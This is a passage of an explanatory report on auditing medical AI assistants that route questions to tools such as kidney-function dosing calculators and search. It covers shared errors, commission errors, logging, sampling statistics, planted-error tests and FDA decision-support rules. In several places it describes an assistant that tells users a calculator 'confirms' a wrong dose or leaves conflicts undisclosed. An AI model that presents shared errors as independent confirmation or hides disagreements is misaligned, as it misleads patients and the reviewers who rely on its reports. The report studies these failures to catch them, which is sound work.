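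Errors that the assistant and the tool share are the hardest to find, because they look like confirmation. When the assistant and the dosing tool both use the same wrong estimate of kidney function, the assistant can truthfully tell the patient that two methods agree on 20 mg. Experiments that give assistants false tool results can't measure this problem, because the researchers choose results that contradict the right answer. AgentMD shows how the problem could arise in practice: a language model writes the calculators, so if another model misreads the same research in the same way, its answer will match the calculator's.

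### Weighing the benefit against the concealment

Whether a tool makes an assistant safer depends on how many errors remain and how many of them somebody catches:

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors that someone catches)

With medical calculators, the GPT-based models' error rate fell from 64% to 4.8%. Even if users caught none of the errors made with calculators, they would have to catch more than 92% of the errors made without them for the calculators to increase the number of uncaught errors. That is very unlikely, so the calculators are worth having.

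The answer is less clear when the tool is only a little better than the assistant. In the drug-interaction example, the assistant is wrong 8% of the time and the tool 5%. Suppose users notice 40% of the assistant's unaided mistakes, perhaps because it sounds unsure or gives a reason that doesn't fit. Then 4.8% of its answers are wrong and uncaught. If users notice none of the tool's mistakes, that figure rises to 5%, so using the tool slightly increases undetected errors even though it reduces errors overall. As general models improve, more tools will be only a little better than the assistant.

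The same holds for search. The six models that Yang and colleagues used to test instructions answered about 53% of the factual questions correctly without search and 94% with correct search results. Even if every false result led to a wrong answer, more than 44% of the questions would need false results before searching lowered average accuracy. But many of these questions have answers that change over time. On questions drawn from real chat logs, GPT-5.5 gained only one percentage point from searching every time, so even a small share of false results could cancel the benefit.

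Hidden errors can still accumulate when average accuracy looks excellent. Suppose an assistant as accurate as GPT-5.4 answers 10,000 factual questions and the search results are false for 2% of them. Without those results, it would answer about 147 of the 200 affected questions correctly. With them, it would switch to a wrong answer on 54 of those 147, at GPT-5.4's measured rate. If it warned users as often as the main group of models did, about two of the 54 wrong answers would include a warning.

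The 2% is invented, because none of these studies measured how often tools return false results in ordinary use. That rate is the most basic missing number, and builders need a separate one for errors that could hurt someone. Tools probably fail most on unusual patients, so an overall rate from routine questions would understate how often they fail on those patients.

These studies also don't show how much a tool's support for a wrong answer changes how often people catch it, and the formula depends on that difference. Researchers could measure it by showing similar users the same wrong answer with and without a tool's support, and could test at the same time whether a warning changes what people do. If every answer carried a warning, users would soon dismiss the warnings, as doctors dismiss alerts.

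The missing safety comparison would have one model answer the same questions with and without tools, and doctors grade the errors in both sets of answers by severity. Researchers would need about 4,700 questions in each of two separate groups to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the rate of dangerous errors from 1% to 0.5%. Using the same questions in both groups could reduce that number. The studies of whole cases used 20, 72 and a few hundred patients, enough to detect a large change in average quality but far too few to detect that drop in dangerous errors.

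The usual way of scoring medical AI would miss the concealment even in a study of that size. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* describes this method as comparing a single response to a fixed input with a reference answer. That score can't distinguish an assistant that abandoned the right dose from one that never had it. It also can't show how often an assistant and its tool agree on something false in real use.

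## Auditing a system that routes questions

An assistant that replaced a correct dose with a tool's wrong result needs a different fix from one that never had the correct dose. An audit has to start with a record of each stage to tell these two failures apart.

### What to record

This is what the record might contain if the assistant had entered the rivaroxaban patient's weight of 137 pounds as kilograms.

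| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and facts from the user | Is 20 mg right? Age 78, female, 137 pounds, creatinine 1.0 mg/dL |
| Assistant's answer before the call | 15 mg, from a clearance of 45 mL/min |
| Inputs sent to the tool | Age 78, female, 137 kg, creatinine 1.0 mg/dL |
| Tool's result and version | 100 mL/min; Cockcroft-Gault calculator, version 2.3 |
| Final answer | 20 mg |
| What the user saw | "A dosing calculator confirms that 20 mg is right." |

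A reviewer could find the wrong unit, the commission error and the undisclosed conflict in about a minute. Without the second and third rows, the case would look like a successful tool call.

Making the assistant write down an answer before each tool call may change what it does next, for example by making it more likely to keep that answer when the tool returns a different one. The builder can instead run a sample of questions separately with the tools switched off. This doesn't affect the live system, but answers vary between runs, so each question needs several attempts.

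Recording a model's version is difficult because the provider may change the model without changing its name. *LeakBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build clinical models, logs both the name of the model it requested and the name the provider returned, but a match between them doesn't rule out such a change.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record called MedLog. It has nine fields, including the model version, the inputs, the outputs and, where possible, what later happened to the patient. The system opens a record when a model starts work and adds to it afterwards, so even a failed call has a record.

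The patient's outcome is the hardest field to fill and probably the most valuable. An intensive care unit in Bern used MedLog to monitor a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. The model's predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results got older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Bedside staff could hardly have noticed, because the model also gives no warning when a patient is fine.

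A log records what a tool returned, but not whether the result changed the answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers trace AI agents, explains that finding out requires running the case again with the result removed or altered. The model's explanation of how it used the result is only a self-report. The survey therefore recommends spending money on replays and human labelling before recording every step in finer detail.

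The entries should also be in one place. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how companies scatter such information across configuration files, software logs and email threads, which makes it hard to reconstruct an incident. But a complete log of health questions is an attractive target for thieves, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns. The paper recommends redacting sensitive inputs, among other measures. A builder should redact selectively, removing the patient's name, which the audit doesn't need, but keeping her weight, because the mistake would be hidden without it.

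### The measures

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed calls | Unrouted questions that needed a call ÷ all questions that needed one | An assistant that routes everything scores zero |
| Discordance | Calls where the saved answer and the tool's result differ ÷ all calls | It can fall because the two share more errors |
| Disagreements each side wins | Disagreements where that side was right ÷ all checked disagreements | The tool can win most of them and lose the dangerous ones |
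| Commission errors | Correct saved answers dropped for a wrong result ÷ correct saved answers that met a wrong result | An assistant that ignores its tools scores zero |
| Disclosed conflicts | Major disagreements mentioned to the user ÷ all major disagreements | Users may ignore the warnings |
| Dangerous errors per 1,000 questions | Estimate from a checked sample | It falls when people ask more easy questions |

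Discordance is the easiest of these measures to misread. A builder who hasn't saved the assistant's first answer may compare the tool's result with the final answer instead. In the drug-interaction example with independent errors, the assistant and the tool disagree on 122 of 1,000 questions, or 12.2%. If the assistant starts adopting the tool's answer every time, discordance measured this way drops to zero, even though the assistant's first answers are no more accurate than before.

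Using the saved answer fixes that problem, but a fall in disagreements from 122 to 70 could still mean either that the assistant has improved or that it and the tool now make the same 30 errors.

A single agreement figure can also hide which way the assistant and the tool differ. For this reason, FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, written in 2007 for makers of medical tests, discourages reporting overall agreement alone. Suppose a tool warns about 20 of 1,000 drug pairs, and the assistant agrees with only two of the warnings but with all 980 of the "safe" results. Overall agreement is 98.2%, even though the assistant contradicts 18 of the 20 warnings. The builder should report agreement on warnings and on "safe" results separately.

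To estimate how often the assistant fails to call a tool when it should, an auditor has to take a random sample of the questions it answered alone, run the tool on them and check both answers. An audit that counts commission errors, in which the assistant accepts a wrong tool result, should also report the share of correct tool results that the assistant rejected. Otherwise, the builder may reward an assistant for ignoring good tools.

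The rate of dangerous errors matters most, and the builder should define "dangerous" before anyone looks at the answers. One workable definition is an answer that could cause death, hospital admission or lasting harm if the user followed it. The builder should also report the rate for each kind of question. If 1,000 questions about blood thinners produce five dangerous errors, adding 1,000 harmless questions about hay fever halves the overall rate without making the system any safer.

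### Checking the agreements

Auditors who review only the disagreements, because there are few of them and at least one side must be wrong in each, will miss the errors that both sides share. In the drug example with 30 shared errors, an assistant that always defers gives 50 wrong answers, but only 20 of them are among the disagreements. The auditors would report an error rate of 2% when the real one is 5%.

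Some laboratory scientists have made the same mistake when comparing a new test with an old one. They used a third test only on samples where the first two disagreed and counted all the others as correct. The FDA rejects accuracy estimates made this way, even if the third test is a perfect reference standard, because two tests that agree may both be wrong. At least some of the samples where they agree also need checking against the reference standard. Rerunning either original test doesn't help, and neither does asking the assistant if it is sure.

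Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen agreements and find no dangerous error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the general formula for *n* checks with no events:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

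For 300 checks, the limit is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick approximation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this "rule of 3", which drug companies use for side effects they haven't yet seen.

| Agreements checked, with no dangerous error | Highest plausible rate | Dangerous errors this would allow in 100,000 agreed answers |
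|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 990 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A limit of 1% may be good enough for a pilot at one clinic. It is weak for a common question to an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, which might soon answer that question 100,000 times. One dangerous error in the sample of 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every dangerous error. If they notice only 80%, the limit for a sample of 300 in which they found none is about 1.2%.

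To estimate the overall rate of dangerous answers, the builder has to weight the two samples by how common agreements and disagreements are. Suppose 10,000 questions produce 700 disagreements and 9,300 agreements. Reviewers check 200 of the disagreements and find eight dangerous final answers (4%), then check 300 of the agreements and find none. The estimate for all 700 disagreements is 4%, or 28 dangerous answers. For the agreements, the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.99%, so they could contain up to 92 more, and the reviewers' next hour is better spent checking agreements.

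The estimate is also fragile, because each checked agreement stands for 31 others. If reviewers had found one dangerous error in the 300, the estimate would have jumped from 2.8 to 5.9 per 1,000. Cronin and Vickers show the same problem in cancer screening in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). In their invented example, 400 people have a normal scan and doctors biopsy only 40 of them. The scan's estimated sensitivity is 77% if two of the 40 have cancer and 87% if only one does.

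A builder with few reviewers can check a larger share of the questions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about blood thinners, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The builder should still draw part of the sample at random from all questions, because it may not have guessed which ones are dangerous.

### Blinded expert review

At least two doctors or pharmacists should rate each answer separately, with cases where the assistant and the tool agreed mixed in with cases where they disagreed. The reviewers shouldn't know whether the assistant used a tool or what the tool returned, since radiologists report fewer discrepancies when they have seen the first reading. Phrases such as "the calculator confirms" must also be removed from the answers. Once the ratings are final, the reviewers can use the log to work out where each error began.

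Blinding doesn't protect against a mistake that the reviewers share with the software. A pharmacist who habitually compares eGFR with the rivaroxaban cut-off would approve the 20 mg dose. Reviewers therefore need the drug label in front of them, and where authorities disagree, someone should decide in advance which rule applies. The builder should also publish how often the reviewers agreed with each other, because a small change in the error rate is hard to interpret when agreement is low.

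### Tests with wrong tool results

If a tool is usually right, ordinary logs will contain few cases of the assistant handling a wrong result. The builder can create such cases in a test copy of the system, where no real user will see them.

Yang and colleagues offer a good design to copy. They ran the same questions with unaltered tool results for comparison, and repeated the main tests three times. For the search questions, they chose each false answer in advance so that every model faced the same one. Another AI model judged whether the search answers contained the false content, and it matched the majority of human judges in 98.5% of 200 cases. Builders who use an AI grader should also compare its judgments with those of humans, because the grader can make systematic mistakes.

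The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a weight in the wrong unit, a superseded drug label or another patient's blood test. They should also be believable. In the arithmetic test, models accepted roughly half of the altered results that kept the correct sign, even on problems they could solve alone. The builder would learn much less from changing our patient's clearance from 45 to 4,500 than from changing it to 58.

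For each planted error, the builder should record whether the assistant gave up a correct answer and whether it told the user about the conflict. To turn the resulting rates into errors per 1,000 calls, the builder also has to check a sample of real tool results to see how often they are wrong.

### Retesting after a change

The builder should repeat the tests after any change to the assistant, the tool, the tool's description or the data behind it. For example, the maker of a kidney calculator might respond to the pharmacy organisations' statement of June 2026 by switching from Cockcroft-Gault to eGFR. The tool could keep its name and return no error message, but patients near a cut-off would start to get different doses.

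Average scores can hide this kind of change. If an update corrects 15 answers in a set of 500 and breaks 12 others, accuracy rises by 0.6 percentage points. Someone should read the 12 newly wrong answers before the update goes live, because one of them might involve an overdose. Since a provider can change a model without changing its name, the builder should run the same small set of questions every week or so, even when nothing appears to have changed.

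### What to show the user

When a disagreement would change care, the message to the user should start with what to do and then give both results and the reason they differ. The woman on rivaroxaban might see this:

> It's best to speak to your pharmacist or doctor before you change your dose. The drug's label uses a kidney estimate that comes to 45 for you, which means 15 mg a day. Your lab report shows 58, which would suggest 20 mg, but that number comes from a different formula. I used a weight of 62 kg. Is that right?

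The application should insert this kind of message itself. If the assistant and the tool disagree about whether someone needs emergency care, the message should give the more urgent advice first and the explanation later.

When the assistant and the specialist tool agree, the assistant shouldn't present this as independent confirmation unless they used different evidence. A doctor or pharmacist should be able to see the formula, the inputs, any missing data, and the source with its date. Nobody has established which wording works best, so the builder should test several on real users by asking what they would do next.

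### US regulation

In the United States, decision-support software can count as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some of this software, and FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets that law. The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public FDA briefing. The guidance is not binding, but a builder would need a good reason to ignore it.

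Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

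For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the maker state who the software is for and what inputs it needs, and explain in plain language how it works and how well it did in studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected inputs, such as a weight of 137 kg for a woman who is 160 cm tall. The most useful information should come first, to avoid overloading the reader. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the information.

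At the briefing, an official said that a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA doesn't prescribe a usability test, though it may ask for evidence from one. Even when professionals can review the basis, as the criterion requires, a busy doctor may accept the answer without doing so. A builder could test for this by showing 20 pharmacists the recommendation based on 137 kg and counting how many catch the error.

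Adding a tool can change an assistant's legal position. The FDA does not intend to enforce its medical device rules against software that uses a radiologist's written findings to suggest a single clinically appropriate diagnosis for a professional to review. If the same software also analyses the image, the agency intends to oversee it as a device. An assistant that starts calling an X-ray classifier could therefore come under FDA oversight.

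Software that gives recommendations to patients fails the third criterion, no matter how clearly it shows the basis for them. A dosing tool for the woman on rivaroxaban seems to fail for this reason, but the status of a general-purpose assistant is less clear. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the guidance sets no new policy for consumer products such as health chatbots and symptom checkers. The FDA's older policies still apply to them.

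The agency is now considering rules better suited to these systems, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). In it, the agency suggests stronger controls for functions aimed at patients, who are less able to spot errors (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). It also asks whether using external tools calls for extra evaluation or oversight (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

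The paper's options for monitoring products after release are close to the audit described here. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by the consultancy Innolitics, lists repeated benchmark tests, independent clinicians' review of real inputs and outputs, and checks for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asks how to handle updates to a model that belongs to another company. None of this is required yet. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November. For now, software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so the device rules don't oblige its maker to run any of these checks.
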